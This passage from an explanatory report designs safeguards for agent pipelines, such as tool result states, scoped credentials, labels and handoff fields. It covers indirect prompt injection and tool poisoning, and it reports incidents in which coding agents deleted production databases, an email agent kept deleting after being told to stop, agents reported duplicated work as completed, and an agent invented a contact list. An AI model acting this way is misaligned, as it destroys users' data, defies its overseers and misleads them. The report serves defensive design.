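A call can also stop partway. `delete_server` might remove a server but leave its disk, or delete two of a customer's three servers before it times out. Retrying the whole call could repeat the finished parts, and a check that looks only for the server would miss the disk. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore check every part of the intended result. In one of their tasks, an invoice record can exist with some fields missing, so confirming that it exists doesn't show that the task is complete.

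Their check can answer true, false or unknown, because a recent change may not be visible yet. But their published procedure returns "failure" when it runs out of retries, even if the last check was inconclusive. An executor that reads "failure" after a refund might reasonably try to pay the customer another way. The hosting firm's tools should keep the uncertainty in the reply, with states such as these:

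- Done: the server and its disk are gone, with the time at which the tool confirmed it.
- Refused: nothing has changed, with the reason.
- Accepted: the request is in a queue and the server is still running.
- Partly done: the server is gone, but the disk remains.
- Unknown: the tool can't tell, so nobody should retry without the same key.

The harness should store the state as well as pass it to the model. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes an agent that records "order placed" before the database confirms the order, and still treats the order as placed after it fails. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a system that keeps enough evidence to distinguish completed, cancelled, pending and compensated actions after a crash. Without that evidence, a restarted executor might have no record of a refund.

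The agent's final report is a poor way to detect duplicates. In 90% of the runs in which Li found a duplicate, the agent had reported the task as completed.

### Deletions that people can undo

No set of conditions will cover every hazard, so the hosting firm should also make mistakes easier to undo. `delete_server` could switch the server off and keep its disk for 14 days before a separate program, which the executor can't access, erases it. A customer whose website was taken down by mistake would probably complain within that time, and the firm could restore it.

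At 200 closures a day, the firm would store about 2,800 disks, each holding a former customer's data. This would increase the risk of outsiders seeing private data, which is one of the firm's listed losses. The firm would need to encrypt the disks and allow immediate erasure when a customer asks. It should also have `delete_server` return "switched off, erasure due on 21 October" instead of "deleted", which would no longer be true.

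This approach doesn't work for emails or payments. *Cordon* holds such actions back until the checks have passed, because the system can only try to compensate for them afterwards. For example, even if a firm recovers a mistaken refund, the customer has still received the money and been asked to return it.

### Whose authority the tool uses

The hosting firm's tools act with the executor's access rights, which cover every server. Suppose a customer writes, "Please close my other server too, 4417", but 4417 belongs to someone else. If the executor calls `delete_server`, the tool deletes 4417 even though the customer has no right to delete it, because the tool checks only the executor's rights. Security engineers would call the executor a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own powers on someone else's behalf. The tool has to check who owns the server, since matching the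 server to the ticket doesn't help when the customer wrote the ticket.

Narrower credentials limit the damage when a check fails. Google recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs, and adjusting them to the task. For each closure, the hosting firm could create a credential that works on one server and expires after an hour. An executor that misread one ticket could then delete only that customer's server. It could still do so too early, so the backup check remains necessary.

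Approvals need a similar link to the power to act. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a person who approved a software change on GitHub, the code-sharing site, typically held the credential needed to make it. With an agent, a person may review the change while the agent holds the credential, so the agent can act without the approval. The paper proposes giving the credential to a separate program that checks the pending action against the approval record before the action proceeds. At H4, the executor would send this program a request to delete server 4417, and the program would block it unless the engineer had approved deleting that server.

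### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and the results of its tool calls as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in a web page, ticket or file that an agent will read. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read files from a private project and publish them in a public one. The agent may have had permission for both actions, and the harm came from combining them.

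Other agents can pass such instructions on. If a customer writes "Delete the server at once" in a ticket, and the intake and planning agents both copy the line, the executor receives it as an order from the planning agent, with no sign that a customer wrote it. The records should therefore mark which text came from outside the firm.

Attackers can also mislead an agent through the descriptions it uses to choose its tools, an attack called "tool poisoning". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how agents find and call tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%.

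Recent measurements suggest that agents resist most standard attacks, and that stopping the rest also prevents a good deal of useful work. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, reports 2,847 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert an agent from a user's task. Without extra protection, the attacks succeeded in 1.6% of runs and the agent completed 80.6% of the users' tasks. A strict defence cut successful attacks to 0.1%, but completed tasks fell to 69.4%. That is about 43 fewer successful attacks and about 320 fewer completed tasks. The hosting firm might accept that loss for deletions but not for reading tickets.

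Just before an action, Shu's own mechanism checks that nothing relevant has changed since the system authorised it. This check made no difference to either figure. In separate tests it blocked every change it was designed to detect, but it can't help if the agent was already following planted instructions when it asked for authorisation.

These results come from one researcher's preprint, and tests with a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how well a defence would hold up against someone who keeps trying. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can adapt to the defence. Even if each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, a customer who filed 50 malicious tickets would more likely than not succeed at least once.

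Firm limits on what the agent can do are therefore safer than relying on it to spot every trick. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a system called CaMeL, which separates planning from execution and checks later tool calls against explicit policies. If the hosting firm used a similar design, text in a ticket could supply a server's ID but could not add a deletion to the plan.

### The calendar agent

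Doshi and colleagues use their calendar agent, which revealed a medical appointment to the user's coworkers, to show how a hazard can lead to rules that software enforces. The agent has tools for listing events, updating an event and sending an email. The appointment, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, clashed with a work meeting with Bob. The user agreed to move the meeting to 3 pm but did not approve the wording of the email.

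Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses in their STPA. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell all other attendees.

Software can't reliably judge what counts as "essential" or "promptly", so they turn each requirement into a rule that it can test:

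- Privacy: an event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. Every email must leave out data that is private to its recipient, though users can confirm how private something is.
- Notification: after each call to `update_event`, the next calls must send one email to every attendee.

Bob isn't attending the appointment, so the privacy rule bars sending him its title, whether or not a model recognises that the appointment is sensitive.

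The proposal has four levels of enforcement, and a separate program would apply them by intercepting every tool call:

| Level | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data must not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Lets the action through without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
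| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email may include private information |

Confirmation is only for ambiguous or high-stakes cases, since people who get too many requests stop reading them properly.

The rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest a conservative policy of blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would forbid an email that the notification rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which avoids this problem.

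The phrase "anything derived from them" is harder to apply. The agent chose 3 pm because of the private appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is private too, and no notification could go out without the user's confirmation. Somebody has to decide which derived facts are harmless. The notification rule has the same weakness as the refund. If the email tool times out, the program can't determine whether Bob has received his one email.

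### Labels for tools and a formal check

To enforce the privacy rule, the program needs information on which data are private and which tools send data outside. MCP offers only a few optional annotations and advises users to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for at least three things: what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), how confidential its data are, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A program could then stop anything labelled "private" from reaching a tool labelled "external write". If a tool marked text as "unsure" for personal information, the program would ask the user.

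An MCP server can already declare a tool idempotent, but only as a hint. Li recommends adding a standard place for an idempotency key, a way to check the result of every write, and a stated limit on how long a request can stay in progress. With that limit, a harness using a tool that doesn't accept keys could safely wait for the limit to pass and then check the result.

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model contains tools, steps and labelled messages. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool without authorisation, then used the Alloy Analyzer to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data went into an email when the rules were absent, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. It also confirmed that the agent could still create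 an event, move it and email the participants, so the design did not prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

The result is a proof about a small model rather than a working agent. It doesn't cover sequences longer than the limit or real calendar software that behaves differently from its description. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the calls.

The proof also assumes that the labels are true. If a tool from an outside supplier labels private notes "public", the program will let them through. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted suppliers or having someone certify the labels. The hosting firm can probably trust the labels on tools it writes itself. But customers write some of the text in its tickets, so it should label that text "untrusted" by default.

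### Coding agents that deleted live data

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but the volume also held the live data and the backups.

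Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but in practice gave broad powers. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent found the token in an unrelated file. The newest usable backup was three months old, and staff had to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

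These reports rely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed Railway's design more than the agent. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That is plausible, but the model wrote this explanation afterward, and it isn't a record of how the model reached its decision. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are stronger evidence, because an engineer can check both.

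In another case, Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website on the same cloud infrastructure as an existing site, DataTalks.Club. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude advised against sharing the infrastructure. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems, but forgot to supply the state file listing what already existed, so the agent created duplicates. He asked the agent to identify them and then uploaded the missing file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates first. Instead, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command on everything in the file. Both sites went down, and the existing site lost two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore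 the data within about a day.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | It destroyed everything in the file when Grigorev wanted only the duplicates removed |
| Human error | Someone left a powerful token where the agent could find it | Grigorev supplied the file late and assumed that the agent would finish the clean-up first |
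| Permissions | The token worked on live systems as well as staging | The agent could destroy live systems |
| Missing safeguards | Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume | Nothing protected the database from deletion, and the snapshots went with it |

A token limited to staging would have turned the PocketOS agent's wrong guess into an error message. It is less clear that narrower permissions would have helped Grigorev, who wanted the agent to change live infrastructure. Deletion protection or a clearer instruction would have helped him more. In both cases, a recent backup that the agent's credentials could not access would have limited the loss whatever the agent did. The hosting firm should store its confirmed backups where the credentials that `delete_server` uses cannot access them.

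Written instructions did not protect PocketOS. The agent said afterwards that it had broken its rules, and Techzine concludes that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls. Such accidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. Press reports like these can't show how often agents delete live data, because uneventful runs don't make the news.

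Grigorev has since decided to protect his systems against deletion, run destructive commands himself and regularly test that he can restore the database. The hosting firm also needs to test restores, because its rule requires someone to confirm only that a backup exists, not that it can be used to restore a server.

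## Passing a task to another agent without losing its conditions

A tool's checks cover only the conditions built into it. Any other condition has to reach the executor through H1 and H2, where one agent describes the job to the next in its own words. An omission leaves the condition out. A distortion gets the facts wrong, for example by reporting a backup that doesn't exist. A loss of force keeps the condition in the record, perhaps accurately, but in a form that no longer prevents any action.

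Suppose a customer asks the hosting firm to close server 4417 on 14 October, and the firm has no confirmed backup. The two records might read like this (all the wording is invented):

| | H1: intake agent to planning agent | H2: planning agent to executor |
|---|---|---|
| Condition intact | "Close 4417 on 14 October. Do not delete it until the backup service confirms a backup. It hasn't yet." | "Do not delete 4417 until the backup service confirms a backup. If it hasn't by 14 October, leave the server running and alert the engineer." |
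| Omission | "Close 4417 on 14 October." | "Delete 4417, then refund €40." |
| Distortion | "Close 4417 on 14 October. Backup exists." | "Backup confirmed. Delete 4417, then refund €40." |
| Loss of force | "Close 4417 on 14 October. Backup not confirmed yet, but the customer is in a hurry." | "Delete 4417, then refund €40. Note: backup confirmation pending." |

Loss of force is the hardest to notice. In the last row, the executor has an order to delete the server and a separate remark about the backup, with nothing to connect the two. Everything in that row could be true, so checking the facts would not expose the problem. Searching for "backup" would not expose it either, because the word is still there.

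In an example from Sun and colleagues, the handoff record describes a document's missing security approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

### How rewriting weakens a condition

That example comes from the experiment whose test design the hosting firm borrowed. It covered 1,296 runs on six model configurations (five models, one tested with reasoning on and off). In every run, the reviewing model had correctly identified the unmet condition, and the policy did not change afterwards. Any forbidden action therefore came from the record or from how the executor used it.

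Sun and colleagues describe a binding condition with four fields. For server 4417, they would be:

- Stop status: nobody may delete the server yet.
- Prerequisite: the backup service must confirm a backup.
- Owner: the backup team can resolve the problem.
- Fallback: until then, leave the server running and alert the engineer.

When the record carried the condition forward unaltered, it survived in every run and the executor never chose a forbidden action. In the other runs, the model that wrote the record applied one of five transformations. The hosting examples in this table are invented:

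| Transformation | What the writer does | At the hosting firm | Conditions weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | Shortens the record again and again | "4417: close and refund" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | Treats the condition as a detail of a plan already under way | "Deletion is set for 2 pm. Fit the backup in around it." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
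| Convergence | Keeps repeating that the risk is low | "Routine, low-risk closure. Backup noted." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the open question to the next agent | "Executor to look into the backup if necessary" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | Cites an earlier case in place of present permission | "We closed this customer's last server the same way." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

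Other versions of some of these transformations damaged the record less. For instance, putting a deadline ahead of the condition weakened it in 34.2% of runs, though the executor still chose a forbidden action in 28.3%.

"Weakened" records include those that reduced the condition to a caveat or put it off, as well as those that left out the condition or an important field. The figure of 97.2% therefore combines loss of force with omission. The field-by-field results partly separate the two. Under convergence, 63.9% of records lost the stop status but only 37.5% lost the prerequisite, so at least 26% kept the prerequisite while dropping the instruction to stop. In the single-step transformations, which include ownership deferral, more records lost the prerequisite (32.8%) than the stop status (14.8%), so omission probably mattered more there.

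Compression weakened more conditions than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, so the amount of damage to the records did not predict how many forbidden actions followed. This may be because "look into the backup if necessary" leads the executor to use its own judgement, while a very short record gives it less reason to think that anyone has dealt with the matter. The experiment did not test this explanation.

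### Repairing the record or instructing the executor

The firm could respond to a damaged record by restoring the condition or by making the executor more careful. Sun and colleagues compared these on 64 damaged records, running each through two executor set-ups for a total of 128 runs per row:

| Change | Executor recognised the condition | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
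| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except one of the other fields | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |
| Leave the record alone and tell the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Leave the record alone and require authorisation strictly | 85.9% | 0% |

When Sun and colleagues left out the fallback and kept the record's old recommended action, the executor still chose no forbidden actions, so the other fields were enough to prevent the harm in those runs. The full repair is weaker evidence that restoring information prevents harm. Whenever they inserted the fallback, they also replaced the recommended action, so the executor may simply have followed a better recommendation.

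The authorisation check did almost as well at preventing forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the records still contained a weakened condition. This matters when someone else uses the record later. At the hosting firm, a careful executor might refuse to delete 4417, get stuck and hand the job to the engineer at H5. She would receive the same note about a pending confirmation and might be less careful.

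### How far the results carry over

The 85.2% figure depends heavily on the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the record as authoritative, use the fallback if the record contained an explicit block, and treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor following those instructions will act on a record in which the block has become a caveat. Adding an instruction to check for authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%. A firm whose executor already has such an instruction should expect far fewer forbidden actions than the table of transformations suggests.

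The rates of weakening depend on what the writer had to do, not on the executor. In the main comparison, Sun and colleagues introduced deadlines, talk of low risk and earlier cases, so the 76.7% for ownership deferral is not an estimate of how often agents defer ownership on their own. They also simulated the compression over several steps by having a model produce all the stages in one response.

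Still, conditions can weaken without much pressure. In a smaller comparison, an ordinary summary over two simulated steps weakened the condition in all 48 runs and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of them. The summary also differed in format from the intact record, which may explain part of the loss.

Models differed widely in how often they weakened conditions. Across the whole main experiment, including the unaltered records, DeepSeek's V4-Pro without reasoning weakened 70.4% of conditions, while GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% and never led to a forbidden action. In a further test of seven configurations, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% without reasoning and 17.6% with it, so more reasoning did not reliably help.

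The scoring seems sound for the overall result but less so for individual fields. Five other language models judged the records without knowing how each had been produced. They agreed with the main scoring about 93% of the time on whether the condition still worked, but only 65% of the time on whether the record named an owner.

The tasks were invented, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, so the percentages can't be applied to a real firm, and the hosting firm would have to measure its own rate. The experiment does show that one model can understand a condition and the next can still act against it because of the message passed between them.

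### Omissions that nobody arranged

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for another purpose, shows how often details are lost unintentionally. It required language models to build working AI agents for business tasks such as reviewing documents and preparing slides. In the paper's own set-up, one agent interviewed a simulated business user and then gave instructions to a coding agent. The coding agent saw only what the first agent wrote and started a new conversation each time.

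The first agent had the name of the field where attached files would arrive, `file_data`. If it did not pass on that exact name, the coding agent had to guess. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 told the coding agent that the document's text would be in the input. The resulting program looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so it never read the contract it was supposed to review.

Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds and found this kind of loss in 29, or 9.9%. All 29 were in the three tasks with attachments, where the rate was 23%, and 24 were in a single task, reviewing documents for compliance with rules. The written specification for that task had no section on input format. The affected builds in that task averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

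The audit probably understates the problem. It searched for exact field names, which are easy to find in a program, and could not check whether the first agent had passed on business rules or the user's answers. It also counted the error as the coding agent's when the first agent passed on a detail too late.

Stronger models lost the name less often:

| Model | Builds that lost the name, out of 18 |
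|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

This is some reason to think that better models will reduce omissions, but 18 clean builds are consistent with a loss rate of about 15%. A missing field name also tends to get noticed because the program doesn't work, whereas a deletion goes through more smoothly when its backup condition is missing.

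Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the specification as a file, so that nobody has to paraphrase it. When the same three leading models worked in their makers' own coding software and read that file, none failed to read attachments. However, the same agent both read the file and wrote the code, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the file from the benefit of having no handoff.

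### An instruction lost in compaction

Compaction, in which an agent continues from a summary of its own earlier work, can lose a condition in the same ways. In the best-known example, from February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue was the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, and the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then started deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. It carried on after she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer and shut down the processes.

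Yue said the instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. This is plausible because, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out, the emails take up space in the context window and her instruction was only in the chat.

Her explanation remains unconfirmed, though. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent told her afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her account because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule. A better reason for doubt is that Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. The summary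 could have omitted her rule, weakened it, or kept it intact alongside another instruction that conflicted with it. Only the text of the summary could show which happened, so the hosting firm should save a copy of every summary its software creates.

If the executor's software compacts its history after every 40 closures, a test inbox with only ten closures will never trigger compaction, however often the firm repeats the test.

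After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a separate memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file effectively survives compaction. This protects against losing the rule, but the agent could still fail to follow it, as the PocketOS agent apparently failed to follow its written instructions.

### What studies of wider failures add

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the first large taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. It traces failures to system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. Reid and colleagues cite a finding, apparently from the same study, that poor coordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures. These failures included agents withholding information, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task and acting differently from their stated reasoning. The figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure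 how often handoffs go wrong.

A later study looked at what separates failure from success. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of language models discuss questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, and ran 7,300 tasks in all. They examined 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. This table gives the share of discussions that contained each kind of error:

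| Kind of error | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that the groups differed more in whether they recovered from mistakes than in whether they made them. This follows partly from the definitions, because a group that fails to correct a serious mistake will usually end with a wrong answer. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative. Even among the successful discussions, 91.2% contained at least one error, so a system that depends on nobody making a mistake will soon fail.

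More discussion did not reliably help the group recover. When the first majority was wrong, it stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time. Agents who were right but in the minority failed to change the group's answer more than twice as often as they succeeded. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required facts from several places.

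These results apply only loosely to the hosting firm. They come from debates among open-weight models (models that anyone can download), many of them small, while the firm's agents pass work down a chain without debating. Reid and colleagues cite a closer case by Barrak, who studied a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Both studies suggest that the firm should not rely on the executor to notice a mistake in the plan, and that querying the backup service would help more than asking a second agent for its opinion.

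### Keeping conditions out of the free text

The safest way to stop a model from weakening a condition is not to ask it to rewrite the condition. The planning agent can describe the rest of the job in free text, while the surrounding software copies each condition, word for word, into separate fields. For server 4417, the record might contain two conditions (both invented):

| Field | Backup rule | Customer's own request |
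|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not call `delete_server` on 4417 | Do not call `delete_server` on 4417 |
| Prerequisite | The backup service confirms a complete copy, newer than the last change | The customer's accountant has downloaded September's invoices |
| Owner | Backup team | Customer, by replying to the ticket |
| Fallback | Leave the server running and alert the engineer | Leave the server running and email the customer |
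| Source | Closure policy | Customer's ticket, 9 October |

The backup rule applies to every closure, so software can add it to each record without involving a model. The accountant's invoices are harder, because the intake agent has to notice the request in the ticket and enter it. Once entered, the condition stays in the record's fields, but if the intake agent overlooks it, there is nothing for the fields to preserve. The firm should therefore use its strongest model at intake, or have each ticket read a second time.

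Conditions can still weaken in a fixed format if a model fills it in at every step. When Sun and colleagues had a model compress the record but keep its format, the condition weakened in 27.8% of runs, although the executor chose no forbidden actions. Having software copy the fields avoids this loss, and it should copy them again after each compaction so that the executor starts its forty-first closure with the same conditions as its first.

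If the firm has room for only some of the fields, it should prioritize the stop status. In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues restored one field at a time in newly generated records. The stop status alone prevented every forbidden action, while the prerequisite alone barely helped. The owner alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 21.9%, and the fallback alone reduced them to 10.9%. But an executor given only the stop status can't determine when it may continue, so old servers would accumulate.

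The source field is an addition to the four fields from Sun and colleagues. It lets the receiver check where a statement came from, because agents can treat a record as proof of its own contents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as evidence that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them it did not exist. A source field on the file would have been blank or pointed to the agent that had just created it.

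An extra condition can also make a task run indefinitely, which is one of the firm's listed hazards. This could happen to 4417 if the customer never replies about the invoices, so each condition needs a date on which a person reviews it. Text from a customer may add a condition but must never remove one of the firm's own, since a ticket can contain hidden instructions.

### Restating the conditions and asking questions

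Before the executor starts work, it should restate the conditions to the planning agent, as the receiving clinician does in I-PASS. Repeating the words is a poor test, because an executor can acknowledge a missing approval and then ignore it. The firm should ask what the condition means for the next step:

1. May you delete 4417 now?
2. What has to happen first, and who can confirm it?
3. What will you do if it hasn't happened by 14 October?

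The executor can answer in the same fields that the record uses, so ordinary software can compare the two. If the executor answers yes to the first question while the record contains a block, the software stops the job. This catches a condition that was weakened in the handoff, which a search for the word "backup" would miss.

The evidence for this restatement step is indirect. Hospital formats such as I-PASS combine restatement with several other measures, and Sun and colleagues did not test it. Restatement also can't reveal a mistake that both agents share. If the planning agent's record wrongly states that a backup exists, the executor's restatement will repeat the error. Two agents that run on the same model are particularly likely to misread a sentence in the same way, and using different models only partly protects against this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 models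 by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The executor also needs a way to ask questions. It can now reply only "done" or "stuck" at H2, so an executor with a small doubt must abandon the job or guess. The firm could add a "question" reply and require one whenever a field is empty. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel-booking system. A chatbot sends the booking agent a free-text request that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. When the request is a form with an empty airport field, the booking agent stops and asks.

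An empty field is easy to notice, but one containing "backup confirmation pending" may raise no doubt. The field for a prerequisite's status should therefore accept only a few values, such as "met", "not met" and "unknown", and the software should treat "unknown" as "not met".

Questions also have to reach an agent or service that can answer them. If the executor asks whether the backup is finished, the planning agent may guess confidently from its old notes. The software should send factual questions like this to the backup service, and questions about the plan's purpose to the planning agent. If no answer arrives within a set time, the executor should use the fallback.

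### Checking the conditions again before acting

Even a condition that survives both handoffs can go out of date, as the firm's backups can. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, delay, retry or change of context. For 4417, the software should check the ticket for the customer's reply as well as querying the backup service, rather than rely on the planning agent's report of either condition.

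Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that a late authorisation check can prevent most of the harm from a damaged record, but all the checks worked by changing the executor's instructions or information. The model could still have ignored the changes, and after the mildest instruction it did so in 1.6% of runs. A check in the software that calls `delete_server` doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

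The firm still needs the fields and the restatement with such a check in place, because the check can test only conditions that reached it. It can't cover the accountant's invoices unless the intake agent's entry survives both handoffs. An executor that doesn't know why a deletion failed may also look for another way to finish the job, as the PocketOS agent did when it ran into a credentials problem. The error message should therefore repeat the unmet condition and its fallback, in case the executor didn't get them from the record as it should have.

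## Choosing how much of the earlier work the next agent sees

Suppose the hosting firm's executor breaks off halfway through a closure and another executor takes its place. The new one needs the conditions on the job, in fields that no model has rewritten. The firm must also decide what to do with the rest of the old executor's history, including its tool calls, the replies, its guesses about what went wrong and its plans. It has five options:

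| Option | What the next agent receives | What it preserves | What it loses or carries along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | The task, and the files or systems as they now stand | The work done so far | Loses the reasons for the work and keeps any mistakes in it |
| Full log | Every message, tool call and reply | Everything, including exact errors and failed attempts | Carries along wrong theories and dead ends |
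| Free summary | A model's account in prose | The main events | Loses details and can present guesses as facts |
| Structured notes | Answers to a fixed list of questions | Whatever the questions cover | Loses anything that has no field |
| Fresh start | The original task and the original state | Nothing | Carries no earlier mistakes but repeats all the work |

A full log leaves nothing out, but its length may make the next agent less accurate. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which models' accuracy fell as their input grew, even when it still contained all the relevant information.

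A summary avoids that problem, but no summary is safe for every purpose. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, which can't answer any question that depends on the difference. For example, "Refund issued" could describe a refund that the payment service confirmed or one that timed out. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents that lose track of their progress this way often repeat work until their budget runs out.

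Summaries can also add errors. If the model writing the summary includes a plan of its own, the next agent can't tell that plan from an established fact (*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, 2026). The paper surveys 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and reports that most include a request for decisions and next steps, which makes the model more likely to add its own plan.

Structured notes did better than prose summaries in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.4 take over 739 invented tasks involving conversations, customer orders and reports on coding work. The model met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks when given a prose summary, 52.1% when given structured notes of the same length and 57.9% when given the full history. The notes still did better after the researchers excluded summaries they had cut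 short and tasks in which the note-writer had extra help. But on the customer orders, Kimi K2 scored lower with the notes than with only the latest part of the transcript.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct current state of each task, it met every requirement in 85.3% of the tasks. Providing the state supplies part of the answer, so this result isn't fairly comparable with the other methods. But it suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out the current state from the history.

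### What a missing record costs

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the extra work an agent has to do when it takes over with an inadequate record, which they call handoff debt. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. They had an agent running the open-weight model Qwen begin each task, and interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result and, if a test had failed, after its next edit. This gave 181 interruption points.

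From each point, three successor models took over the same edited files. They were Qwen itself and two other open-weight models of roughly similar size, Gemma and Devstral. Each successor tried all four kinds of record, making 2,172 runs in total. The table gives the median number of steps, counting both the agent's actions and the tools' replies, and the share of tasks solved:

| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
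|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Free summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Compared with files only, the records cut steps by 20% to 59% and cut prompt tokens (the units of text the model reads) by 42% to 63% over the whole run. Even the full log saved tokens overall. Its first prompt was about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes, but the successor then spent fewer turns exploring. The figures for notes somewhat overstate the savings because they leave out the work of writing the notes.

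The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The full log added 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes added 9 to 11 points for Devstral, but their gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance. The full log's gains for those two models are also less certain than they look, because KC and Budathoki ran nine of these tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.
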